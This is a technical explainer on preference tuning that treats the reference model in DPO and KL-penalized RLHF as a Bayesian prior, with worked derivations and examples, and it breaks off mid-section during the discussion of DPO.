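# The reference model as a Bayesian prior in preference learning, and the risk of counting the same preferences twice

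## Preference tuning, reference models and Bayes' rule

Developers use preference tuning, a stage of language model training, to make a model produce more of the responses that people prefer. The training data consists of preference pairs, each containing two responses to the same prompt and a judgement of which is better. Most methods also penalize the model for departing from a second, fixed model, called the reference model. This resembles Bayesian statistics, in which an analyst starts with a belief, called the prior, and revises it using data. The reference model plays the role of the prior, and in both cases the soundness of the result depends partly on where that starting point came from.

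### From base model to tuned policy

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one) given the text so far. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the model also defines a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The distribution defined by the model being trained is called the policy.

Training starts with a base model, which has learned only to predict text, so it may continue a prompt without ever answering it. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, also known as the RLHF Book, Lambert (2025) gives the example of a base model that receives the question "What is the capital of France?" and continues with the same question about Germany and then Italy. Developers address this with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which they keep training the model to predict the next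 token, but on example responses in a question-and-answer format. The resulting SFT model answers questions.

The steps after that took their standard form when Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described how OpenAI turned its base model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations for the SFT stage, which used roughly 13,000 prompts. They then compared model outputs on 33,000 prompts. For each prompt, a contractor ranked four to nine responses. A ranking orders every pair of responses in it, so nine responses yield 36 preference pairs. Contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so the judgements are informative but noisy.

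Those 36 pairs provide less evidence than 36 separate judgements would. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. They got better results by grouping all the pairs from one prompt into a single training element. More generally, a preference dataset can have more rows than independent judgements.

The reward model is a network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number, the reward. Ouyang and colleagues built theirs from an SFT model by replacing its last layer. In the final stage, the policy, which starts as a copy of the SFT model, generates responses to 31,000 prompts without human labels. The reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy towards responses with higher scores. Labelers preferred the outputs of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the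 original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. According to the RLHF Book, the InstructGPT paper does not document whether any prompts were used in more than one stage.

Current pipelines have more stages. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a family of open models, uses SFT, then direct preference optimization (DPO), then reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is right. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect training data, likewise lists SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning as the key parts of modern recipes. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, writes that SFT teaches form, preference tuning teaches taste against a learned judge, and reinforcement learning with checkable rewards teaches judgement against a program. According to the RLHF Book, many training runs with checkable rewards now omit the penalty for departing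 from the reference model. Questions about the reference model as a prior therefore mainly concern the preference stage.

Preference data also no longer have to come from people. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), *Olmo 3*'s preference data include 125,000 pairs in which a large model wrote the chosen response and a much smaller one wrote the rejected response, and another 125,000 pairs that a GPT model judged. The comparison between chosen and rejected responses seems to matter a good deal. When the *Olmo 3* developers kept fine-tuning their SFT model on the chosen responses alone, its scores fell on every evaluation task, whereas DPO on the same pairs raised them.

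### How a comparison becomes a number

A labeler says only which of two responses is better. To get from such verdicts to a numerical reward, developers need an assumption about how rewards produce verdicts, and the usual one is the model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind. Write x for the prompt, y₁ and y₂ for the two responses, and r(x, y) for the reward of response y. The Bradley-Terry model is then

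P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose one response has reward 3 and the other has reward 2. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that a labeler will choose the first response about 73 times in 100. Only the difference enters the formula, so rewards of 103 and 102 give the same prediction, and the reward scale has no natural zero.

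Developers fit the reward model by maximum likelihood, choosing the parameters that make the observed verdicts as probable as possible. To do this, they minimize −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), averaged over the dataset, where y_w is the response that won the comparison and y_l is the one that lost. In the example above, the pair's loss is 0.31 if the labeler picked the response with the higher reward and 1.31 if the labeler picked the other.

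The fit is never close to perfect. Ouyang and colleagues divided their labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of preferences from the labelers they were trained on and 69.6% from the group left out. Some of the errors come from ordinary disagreement between people. Others may come from assuming that one number per response can represent preferences at all. In his lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert objects that preferences drift during labeling and depend on framing. When the responses are complex, he adds, preferences can also run in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, which no assignment of rewards can reproduce.

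### The penalized objective and the DPO loss

With a reward model in hand, the obvious next step would be to train the policy for the highest reward it can get. This tends to go wrong, because the reward model is accurate only for responses similar to those it learned from, and a policy that wanders far enough will find responses that score well for bad reasons. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, add that a penalty on departure also preserves variety and keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer. The standard objective is therefore to choose the policy π that maximizes

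E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref ).

E is the expected value, here the average reward when prompts x come from the training set and responses y come from the policy. π_ref is the reference model, usually the SFT model from which the policy started. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it is the average, over responses drawn from the policy, of log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ), the logarithm of how many times more probable each response is under the policy than under the reference model. The divergence is zero when the two models agree everywhere and positive otherwise. β controls the strength of the penalty for moving away from π_ref, so a smaller β lets the reward move the policy further.

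Suppose there are only two possible responses, with rewards 1 and 0, and the reference model chooses each half the time. Staying at the reference gives an average reward of 0.5 with no penalty, so the objective is 0.5. A policy that picks the better response 90% of the time has an average reward of 0.9 and a KL divergence from the reference of 0.37. With β = 1, its objective is 0.9 − 0.37 = 0.53, slightly better than staying at the reference. With β = 2, its objective is 0.9 − 2 × 0.37 = 0.16, which is worse.

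DPO pursues the same objective without training a separate reward model or running reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues exploit the fact that the best policy for any given reward has an exact formula, which is also what gives the reference model its reading as a Bayesian prior. They use the formula to express the reward through the policy itself, and the loss for one preference pair becomes

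−log σ( β log[ π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ] − β log[ π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ] ).

This is the reward model's loss, with each response's reward replaced by β times the log of the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues call this quantity the implicit reward. Training minimizes the average loss over all pairs, which raises the probability of winning responses relative to losing ones, with both measured relative to their probabilities under the reference model. Pairs that the implicit reward still orders wrongly get larger updates.

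At the start of training the policy equals the reference model, so both ratios are 1, both logarithms are 0, and the implied probability of the labeler's choice is exactly one half for every pair. This is true even where the reference model already strongly favors the winning response. That existing preference doesn't reduce the loss, so the policy must learn the labeler's preference by moving away from the reference. The size of the movement needed depends on β. If β = 0.1 and the policy doubles the probability of the winner and halves that of the loser, the implied preference rises only from 50% to about 53%. To reach 73%, the odds between the two responses must shift by a factor of about 22,000, which amounts to roughly 5% per token if the shift falls entirely on a winning response of 200 tokens.

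### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Bayes' rule is used to revise probabilities when data arrive. For example, say half the coins in a bag are fair and half are bent, and a bent coin lands heads three times in four. If someone draws a coin at random, the probability that it is bent is 50% before any toss, and this starting probability is called the prior.

Four tosses give heads, heads, tails, heads. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability it gives to the data that actually came up. For a fair coin, that sequence has probability ½ × ½ × ½ × ½, or 0.0625. For a bent coin it is ¾ × ¾ × ¼ × ¾, or about 0.105. Bayes' rule states that the revised probability of each hypothesis, the posterior, is proportional to its prior times its likelihood:

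posterior ∝ prior × likelihood.

Here the products are 0.031 for fair and 0.053 for bent. Dividing each by their sum gives posteriors that add up to one, and the probability that the coin is bent is now 63%.

Suppose the same person tosses the coin four more times and again gets three heads and one tail. The posterior from the first batch, 63%, becomes the prior for the second, and the same multiplication gives 74%. Starting from 50% and entering all eight tosses together also gives 74%.

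The order of the batches doesn't matter either. The teaching slides *Balance and Sequentiality in Bayesian Analyses* give the example of estimating the share of films that pass the Bechdel test, a simple check on how films represent women. The analyst initially expects a pass rate of 93%, then sees data from three years, in which two of nine films pass. The expected rate falls to 67%, whether the analyst adds the data in chronological order, in reverse or all at once.

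This convenience has a condition. Tom Loredo, in *ab posteriori ad priori*, gives the general rule for two datasets D₁ and D₂ and a hypothesis H:

p(H | D₁, D₂) ∝ p(H | D₁) × p(D₂ | H, D₁).

The first factor on the right is the old posterior, which now serves as the prior. The second is the likelihood of the new data given the hypothesis *and the data already used*. For fresh tosses of one coin, the extra condition makes no difference. If the coin is bent, the next toss lands heads with probability ¾ whatever the last four did. Statisticians call such batches independent given the hypothesis, and the analyst can drop D₁ from the second factor only when this holds.

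Loredo was responding to a puzzle about a statistical program called BEHR, whose results seemed to depend on the order in which users supplied the datasets. The program approximated each posterior before using it as the next prior, so different orders no longer gave equivalent results. Neural networks have the same problem, since a trained model is at best a rough approximation of an exact posterior.

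Even an exact posterior does not show which data went into it. In *The Structure of Sequential Updating*, Sarnoff (2025) calls the principle that the latest posterior should carry all the relevant information from the past "prior sufficiency". For the coin, this means that the figure of 63% can replace the record of the first four tosses. But a second analyst who receives the figure and a sheet of four results cannot tell from the figure alone whether it already includes those results.

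In preference tuning, the reference model plays the role of the prior, and the preference pairs play the role of the coin tosses. A reference model also doesn't come with a list of the data behind it, and its training may have included the pairs themselves. Rafailov and colleagues recommend using the SFT model that generated the responses. When that model is unavailable, as it can be with public datasets, they first train a reference model to imitate the winning responses, then run DPO on the same pairs. In the coin example, this would mean starting from the 63% that the first four tosses produced, counting those four tosses again and reporting 74% without any new tosses.

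## Why the reference model can be read as a prior

For any given reward, a single policy maximizes the KL-penalized objective, and it has a short formula:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x).

Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) over all possible responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. This π*, the reward-tilted distribution, has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the reference model in the place of the prior and the exponentiated reward in the place of the likelihood.

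### Deriving the formula

Take one prompt and leave it out of the notation. Written as a sum over responses, the objective is

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ).

Differentiating with respect to the probability of one response gives the rate at which the objective changes as that probability grows:

r(y) − β log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) − β.

The reward pushes this rate up. The logarithm pulls it down as the policy's probability for y climbs above the reference model's. If the rate is higher for response b than for response a, then moving a little probability from a to b improves the objective. At the maximum no such move helps, so the rate must be equal for all responses. The final −β is the same for all of them anyway, which leaves the condition

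r(y) − β log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) = c, for some constant c.

Solving for π(y) gives

π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) · exp( −c/β ).

The last factor doesn't depend on y, so it must be the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. This means c = β log Z, which gives the formula. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, derives it the same way and adds that the maximum is unique because the objective is strictly concave.

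The derivation assumes that β is positive, that rewards have an upper bound, and that the policy gives probability zero to any response the reference model gives probability zero. Under the formula, such a response stays at zero whatever its reward, just as a hypothesis with a prior of zero keeps a posterior of zero whatever the evidence. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026) note in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* that a training method whose target is a tilted frozen reference can preserve or reweight the kinds of output the reference already produces, but cannot add new ones.

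The same condition makes DPO possible. It can be rearranged as r(y) = β log( π*(y) / π_ref(y) ) + β log Z. Nobody can compute Z for a language model, because it is a sum over every possible text. But both responses in a preference pair share the same Z, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between their rewards, so β log Z cancels and only the first term, the implicit reward, remains.

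### A worked example with three responses

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, with reference probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards 0, 1 and 2. With β = 1, the calculation is as follows.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | exp(reward) | Product | Tilted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Second | 0.30 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.82 | 0.29 |
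| Third | 0.20 | 2 | 7.39 | 1.48 | 0.53 |

The products sum to Z = 2.79. The third response's probability rises from 0.20 to about 0.53. A response gains probability only if its reward exceeds β log Z, here 1.03, so the second response becomes slightly less likely even though its reward is above the reference model's average of 0.7.

The third response has a probability of only 0.23 at β = 10, but 0.80 at β = 0.5 and more than 0.9999 at β = 0.1.

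Z disappears when the formula compares two responses. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, write the comparison as

log( π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) ) = log( π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂) ) + ( r(y₁) − r(y₂) ) / β.

Bayesians often write their rule in this form, with log posterior odds equal to log prior odds plus the weight of the evidence. In the example, the odds of the third response against the first start at 0.2 to 0.5, or 0.4. The reward multiplies them by 7.39, which gives 2.96. The result keeps the reference model's full preference between any two responses and adds the reward's contribution to it. If two responses have equal rewards, their relative odds are the same as under the reference model, at any β.

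### Maximizing the objective as variational inference

The derivation so far finds the best policy but gives no account of the others, and real training never lands exactly on the best one. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a compact proof that covers every policy. It starts from the KL divergence between an arbitrary policy π and the tilted distribution:

KL( π ‖ π* ) = E[ log π(y) − log π*(y) ], with y drawn from π.

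By the formula for π*, log π*(y) equals log π_ref(y) + r(y)/β − log Z. Substituting gives

KL( π ‖ π* ) = KL( π ‖ π_ref ) − E[ r(y) ]/β + log Z,

and multiplying by β and rearranging gives

E[ r(y) ] − β KL( π ‖ π_ref ) = β log Z − β KL( π ‖ π* ).

The left side is the training objective. On the right, β log Z is constant, so the objective rises only when the policy moves closer to π*. Training therefore shrinks the KL divergence on the right, which measures the policy's distance to π*. The KL penalty on the left instead measures its distance from the starting point, and training trades that off against reward.

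In the three-response example with β = 1, the highest attainable value is log 2.79, or about 1.03. A policy that stays at the reference scores 0.70. A policy that always gives the third response, which has the highest reward, scores 0.39, so it does worse than the untrained reference. Its reward is 2, but the penalty subtracts log 5, or about 1.61.

Training the policy is very similar to variational inference, which statisticians use when a posterior is too hard to compute. They choose a family of manageable distributions and search it for the one with the smallest KL divergence to the posterior. Here the family is every distribution that a network of a given design can represent, and the search is the training run. Dymetman's identity holds for each policy separately, so it still applies when the family doesn't contain π*. Training then aims for the policy in the family that is closest to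 π*.

### From reward maximization to inference

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, used this equivalence to explain why the penalty belongs in the objective. Without the penalty, a policy that maximizes expected reward puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, or on the responses that tie for the highest score. They call this distribution collapse. Better exploration or a better reward model would not prevent it, because even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, any probability on the second-best response would lower the expected reward.

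They give two reasons to want a full distribution rather than only the single best answer, even in tasks such as translation where one output seems enough. The distribution lets developers measure how uncertain the model is. The single most probable output is also frequently poor, so methods that use the whole distribution, for example by sampling several chains of reasoning and comparing their answers, often do better.

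On their account, adding the penalty changes the problem from finding a best response to updating a distribution using evidence, and the mathematics of that update requires the penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes the pressure to collapse to the expected-reward objective itself, but treats the KL term as a counterforce that developers have to tune carefully. The formula supports both descriptions, since for any positive β the target keeps some probability on every response that the reference allows, but that probability may be very small when β is small.

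### The evidence in the update

Bayes' rule needs an observation as evidence, but a reward is only a score. Korbak and colleagues therefore use a yes-or-no variable O from Levine's (2018) tutorial on control as inference, *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*. O = 1 means that a choice is optimal, and Levine defines the probability that O = 1 as exp(reward). Rewards must be zero or less because a probability can't exceed 1. Subtracting the largest reward from all of them meets this requirement without changing the tilted distribution, since every reward shifts by the same amount.

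The rewards in the example then become −2, −1 and 0, and the three responses have probabilities 0.14, 0.37 and 1 of being optimal. To find the probability of each response given that it is optimal, Bayes' rule multiplies these by the prior probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and divides by the sum of the products, 0.378. The result is again 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. With these shifted rewards and β = 1, the training objective can never exceed log 0.378, the log probability of the evidence, which is why the variational literature calls such an objective an evidence lower bound. Levine admits that the exponential may look arbitrary at first and defends it by the natural posterior it produces. Nobody observes O, which is one reason to ask later whether the update is literally Bayesian.

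The idea is older than language models. Levine traces it through work by Todorov, Kappen, Toussaint and Ziebart, who each developed much the same framework under a different name. Dymetman credits Ziegler and colleagues (2019) and two 2022 papers by Korbak and co-authors with bringing the penalized objective into language model tuning.

Levine gives all actions equal prior probability and remarks that this loses no generality, because any unequal prior can go into the reward instead. Likewise, a policy trained with reward r + β log π_ref and a uniform prior has the same optimum as one trained with reward r and prior π_ref. We therefore can't tell from the objective alone which part of the result is prior and which is evidence. To decide that, we have to know where the reference model and the reward each came from.

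Conditioning on optimality works as described when a model writes a response on its own, because each step just appends the chosen token. But when the environment responds unpredictably, as a search engine or a person might, conditioning on a good outcome also conditions on good luck. The resulting agent acts as if it had some control over chance and takes large risks. Levine avoids this by holding the environment's behavior fixed and letting only the policy vary, which turns exact inference into variational inference.

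### Choosing a target and approximating it

Korbak and colleagues value the Bayesian view most because it splits preference tuning into two tasks, either of which can fail without the other. Developers first choose a target distribution, then look for a way to sample from it, at least approximately.

The target can also be defined without exponentiating a reward. If a chatbot must never use a certain word, one can multiply the reference distribution by 1 for texts without the word and by 0 for texts with it, then rescale, which is ordinary conditioning. In the example, ruling out the first response leaves the others at 0.6 and 0.4, in the same proportion as before. Dymetman proves that when rewards are only 0 or 1, the tilted distribution approaches this filtered reference model as β shrinks towards zero.

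A developer could also sample from the tilted distribution without training, by drawing responses from the reference model and keeping each one with probability exp(reward − largest reward), which is 0.14, 0.37 or 1 in the example. About 38% of draws are kept, and these follow the tilted distribution exactly. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026), on simulating reinforcement learning for black-box agents, builds on the same equivalence, proves it for whole trajectories and credits both Korbak and Levine.

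Korbak and colleagues also cite generative distributional control, which minimizes the divergence to a similar target in the opposite direction, KL( π* ‖ π ). Reversing the direction means the method is no longer reinforcement learning, but it obtains comparable results. They attribute the success of these methods to matching a target distribution, since matching works without reward maximization, while reward maximization degenerates without a target. They conclude that reinforcement learning may be the wrong framework for tuning language models. That goes further than the mathematics, which shows only that the two descriptions coincide for this objective.

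Later work has found problems with both steps. Examining the target, GX-Chen and colleagues find that with β = 0.001, which they describe as commonly used, a reward advantage of 0.1 makes one of two responses that are equally likely under the reference model more than 10⁴³ times as probable as the other. Perfect training would then produce a policy that nearly always gives the same answer. So the penalty preserves variety only if β is large enough relative to the differences in reward, and Korbak and colleagues' explanation of why tuned models stay diverse needs that condition.

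Dymetman studies the approximation in a toy model small enough to compute exactly. Its outputs are sequences of three tokens from a three-token vocabulary, and an output is valid if its first and last tokens match, so nine sequences are valid. The policy chooses its third token based only on the second, so it can't represent the filtered reference model. At β = 0.2, the best policy that training finds has 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat one token throughout. At β = 0.1, it has 97% on a single sequence, although the target still spreads its probability over all nine. The same family contains policies much closer to the filtered model, but they score worse on the objective because they produce more invalid outputs.

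The two steps are logically separate, but a developer who lowers β to get a stricter target may also choose one that the network can approximate only by collapsing.

### What the Bayesian view takes for granted

Korbak and colleagues acknowledge several gaps, including that their account takes the reward model as given, with its errors and the biases of the particular workers who supplied the judgements. The Bayesian update can therefore be correct while the evidence it uses is bad. *Catastrophic Goodhart* shows that whether the KL penalty limits the harm depends on how the reward model's errors are distributed. If large errors are rare enough, loosening the penalty can still lead to policies of very high real value. If the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme ones are less rare, some policies reach arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the base model.

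They also concede that the view offers little guidance on settings such as β. An ordinary likelihood has no such setting, because the model of how the data arose determines how strongly each observation counts. Dymetman adds that a value of β means little on its own. To make 90% of outputs valid under a 0-or-1 reward, the tilted distribution needs β = 0.23 if the reference model is valid 10% of the time and β = 0.45 if it is valid half the time. For a reference model already at 90%, no tilt is needed and β is infinite. GX-Chen and colleagues offer another way to interpret β, by finding the value at which two responses become equally probable. In their simulation, one response has reward 0.75 and the other has reward 1 but is less likely under the reference. The formula predicts that the preference flips at β ≈ 0.132, and the trained policy switches between 0.15 and 0.10.

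Practitioners have often avoided the problem. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, the first paper to apply this kind of tuning to language models set a target KL divergence and used a controller to raise or lower β, by at most 2% per update, to stay near it. In Bayesian terms, this adjusts the weight of the evidence to keep the posterior a chosen distance from the prior, which a statistician would need to justify.

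The last gap is that the Bayesian view only partly explains why, in experiments by Bai and colleagues (2022), reward during training grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. Korbak and colleagues could not explain this pattern. If rewards under the reference model follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the best policy, which is the tilted distribution, gains σ²/β in reward at a KL divergence of σ²/(2β²). The gain is therefore exactly proportional to the square root of the divergence. But this relation compares finished policies at different values of β, while Bai and colleagues saw the pattern over the course of training. The Bayesian view does not guarantee that a training run passes through those policies in turn.

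### Distribution or decision-maker

In online discussion, some alignment researchers raised a more basic objection to the argument, that for many tasks the best action isn't random. A model choosing a move, a diagnosis or a line of code should pick whatever looks best given the available information, and a policy that always does so is working as intended. If users want ten different drafts, the reward should include variety directly. On this view, closeness to the original distribution of text has no value in itself, and the penalty is a practical device that keeps the policy exploring and stops it from changing faster than the reward model can follow.

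This reply seems right about decision-making tasks with a trustworthy reward. It also shows that the argument about collapse assumes, with only a brief defense, that a spread of answers is worth having. The reply is weaker where the reward is unreliable. Defenders of the inference view point out that human text already reflects much human knowledge and many human values. It is easier for a reward model to adjust this distribution than to specify good behavior from scratch, and nobody should trust a learned reward enough to discard everything else. The case for the inference view is stronger still if the goal is a good predictor of text, because the tilted distribution is then the predictor's own output under a condition.

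This defence assumes that the prior is a base model. Korbak's doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), describes alignment as conditioning a prior on evidence about human preferences, and specifies the base model as that prior. But the usual reference is an SFT model, which has already moved towards responses that people wrote or chose. Its log odds still enter the formula's result at full weight, just as a base model's would.

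## When the update is a real Bayesian update

In the coin example, Bayes' rule updated the probabilities of hypotheses about the coin, using the tosses as evidence. The reward-tilted distribution has the same algebraic form, but it is a distribution over responses, which aren't hypotheses that could be true or false. If a reference model writes a certain answer 10% of the time, that 10% is a frequency, not a degree of belief that people like the answer.

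### A prior over responses and a prior over rewards

Before they collect preference pairs, developers don't know what people prefer. A Bayesian would represent that uncertainty with a distribution p(r) over reward functions, or over the weights of the network that computes them, and would revise it with the Bradley-Terry likelihood:

p(r | D) ∝ p(r) × ∏ σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ).

The product runs over all preference pairs in the set D. Statisticians have long used this kind of update. Caron and Doucet (2010), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference for Generalized Bradley-Terry Models*, derived simple sampling algorithms for such posteriors. The advantage, according to *Preference Construction* (2025), is that every candidate account of a person's preferences keeps some probability, so the analyst needn't pick one arbitrarily. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) applies the approach to personalized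 language models. Its prior gives several reward dimensions equal expected weight, and a user's comparisons then shift the weights.

Suppose a prompt has two responses, A and B, and there are two equally likely hypotheses about what people prefer. Under the first, 80% of people prefer A, and under the second, 80% prefer B. If a labeler picks A, the probability of the first hypothesis rises to 80%, and the chance that the next labeler also picks A is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%. This calculation doesn't use the reference model's probability of writing A, so the labeler's choice is equally informative about people's preferences whether that probability is 10% or 90%.

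Preference data are evidence about rewards, whereas the KL penalty acts on the distribution over responses. The standard pipeline connects the two through a single fitted reward function, which discards the uncertainty in the posterior over rewards, p(r | D). Keeping the whole posterior would not help much, because the penalized objective is linear in the reward, so averaging it over p(r | D) only replaces r with its posterior mean. For example, a response whose reward is certainly 1 and a response whose reward is equally likely to be 0 or 2 have their reference probabilities multiplied by the same factor.

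Practitioners sometimes use β to express doubt about the reward. In *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) recommend a small β when the reward model is accurate and robust and a larger one otherwise, although in practice they choose it by validation scores. A single β is a crude substitute for a posterior because the same value applies to every prompt and response, whether the labelers gave plenty of evidence about it or none.

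Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue (2023), in *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right*, make a similar criticism of the control-as-inference framework from which Korbak and colleagues took their argument. Conditioning on Levine's optimality variable ignores uncertainty about the reward, so they don't regard it as genuine statistical inference. Their example is an agent on a chain of L states. At each state it can leave without penalty or take a tiny penalty to continue, and the last state is worth +1 or −1 with equal probability. A method based on the optimality variable leaves half the time at every state, so it needs on the order of 2^L attempts to reach the end. Methods that track beliefs about the reward need one or two. Preference tuning on a fixed dataset involves no exploration of this kind, so this particular failure doesn't carry over, but the problem of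 ignoring uncertainty about the reward does.

The prior over rewards also depends on the Bradley-Terry model being roughly right. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that preferences can violate the model without being cyclic. Under the model, if 73% of people prefer A to B and 73% prefer B to C, both reward gaps are 1, so the gap between A and C must be 2 and 88% must prefer A to C. If only 73% do, no rewards fit all three percentages, even though the majority still ranks A over B, B over C, and A over C. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that in such cases, fitting finds the Bradley-Terry model closest to the real preference frequencies in average KL divergence, with more weight on the pairs that the dataset compares more often.

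### Ortega's conditions

Pedro Ortega set out when a KL-penalized update is literally a Bayesian update. Ortega (2026), in *Notes on the Reward Representation of Posterior Updates*, starts from one joint distribution P over everything involved. In the notation used here, that means the response y and some signal z, given the prompt x. The reference model is P(y|x). The update counts as Bayesian only if the tilted distribution equals P(y|x, z) under the same P. Setting the two equal gives

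r(x, y)/β − log Z(x) = log( P(y|x, z) / P(y|x) ) = log( P(z|x, y) / P(z|x) ).

The right-hand side is the conditional pointwise mutual information between the response and the signal. It is the log of the ratio between the signal's probability given this response and its average probability. Under this requirement, the designer can freely choose only a constant for each prompt, and the rest of the reward must be β times that log ratio.

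The ratios must average to 1 under the reference model, or the updated probabilities would not sum to 1. In the earlier three-response example with β = 1, the ratios are 0.36, 0.97 and 2.65, and they average to 1 when weighted by the reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Dividing by Z guarantees this for any rewards. It also cancels any constant added to all the rewards for a prompt, so only the differences between those rewards can be recovered from the update.

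Using one joint distribution also constrains the updates for different values of the signal z. The updated distributions P(y|x, z), weighted by P(z|x), must average to the reference model P(y|x), by the law of total probability. An analyst who picks a reward for each value of z separately will usually break this rule.

Ortega adds a condition for updates that run in both directions, from signal to response and from response to signal. If the value of a situation depends only on what the agent knows, not on the order in which it learned it, then the rewards for the two directions must match after subtracting each one's baseline. A designer can choose the rewards for one direction, but that choice determines the rewards for the other. When these requirements fail, Ortega calls the update "posterior-like", meaning that it has the form of a Bayesian update, but no single joint distribution produces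 it.

The labeler's verdict, the obvious candidate for z, doesn't work because once training has fixed the reference model's weights, learning that a labeler preferred A to B doesn't change the probability that the model will write A next. The mutual information between the verdict and the model's output is therefore zero, the reward has to be constant, and literally conditioning on the verdict leaves the reference model unchanged. One could argue that the update is real because a base model is a forecast of human writing, and people's choices reveal something about what they would write. But the size of that update would depend on how closely people's preferences match their writing, and developers don't set β by measuring that.

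### The acceptance event

For a single update, there is a way to satisfy Ortega's requirement with almost any reward, which is to invent the signal. Add a yes-or-no event, "accepted", with

P( accepted | x, y ) = exp( (r(x, y) − r_max) / β ),

where r_max is the largest reward for the prompt. This is the optimality variable again, with the reward shifted and divided by β, a form that *Optimization Algorithm for Feedback and Feedforward Policies towards Robot Control* (2021) also uses. Conditioning on it gives the reward-tilted distribution.

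The construction works only if the reward is bounded above. Conditioning on an event with probability 1/100 can make a response at most 100 times more probable, so if rewards have no upper limit, no event of positive probability can produce the tilt. The event also isn't unique, because halving every acceptance probability gives the same posterior. The update therefore doesn't determine how often acceptance happens.

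Because this always works, a single update taken alone can't fail Ortega's test. An update can fail only when z has a meaning independent of the formula, or when several updates must fit into one joint distribution. In the usual case, the likelihood of the optimality variable is only a non-negative weighting term, as the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes.

An observation, unlike a weighting term, could have come out differently. In the three-response example, the 62% of the reference model's responses that would fail are distributed 0.70, 0.30 and 0 across the three responses. Mixing them with the 38% that pass gives back the reference probabilities. Nobody trains a model on the failing branch. Developers assume that a response passed, without checking whether it did, and ask what it would then look like.

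The event can still have a human meaning. In *BRAIn*, Pandey, Nandwani and colleagues (2024) take the SFT model as the prior and introduce a variable G for whether a response is good. They assume that a labeler prefers response i to response j with probability g_i / (g_i + g_j), where g_i is the probability that response i is good. A labeler would choose with these probabilities if they picked one of the two responses at random, accepted it with probability g, and otherwise drew again. They prove that, under this assumption, the distribution of responses given G = 1 is the usual KL-penalized optimum.

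This interpretation fixes β, because Pandey and colleagues use one parameter for both the noise in labelers' verdicts and the strength of the tilt. With rewards on the ordinary Bradley-Terry scale, that parameter is 1. A response with a reward 1 higher than another's then wins 73% of comparisons, at odds of 2.7 to 1, and is 2.7 times as likely to be acceptable. At β = 0.1, the ratio of acceptance probabilities becomes 22,000 to 1, although labelers still choose the better response only 73% of the time. Using β = 0.1 is equivalent to requiring ten independent acceptances of the same response. Developers may have good reasons to require that, but they can't derive those reasons from the labelers' verdicts.

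*BRAIn* performs well in tests, but this is weak evidence for its Bayesian interpretation. On a dialogue dataset, a language model judge preferred its outputs to the dataset's own responses 74% of the time, compared with 67% for DPO. But under Bradley-Terry, it has the same target distribution as other methods. When Pandey and colleagues removed a component that reduces gradient noise, the win rate according to the training reward model fell from 95% to 59%, so the gain seems to come mostly from better estimation.

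Even when G is meaningful, the update concerns which of the reference model's responses people would accept, and it takes the acceptance probabilities as known. The preference pairs were already used to determine those probabilities, and p(r | D) still represents any uncertainty about their values.

### DPO as a fit without a prior over rewards

DPO merges the two steps, so it might seem to merge the two priors as well. Written slightly differently, its predicted probability that y_w beats y_l is

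σ( β log[ π(y_w|x) / π(y_l|x) ] − β log[ π_ref(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ] ).

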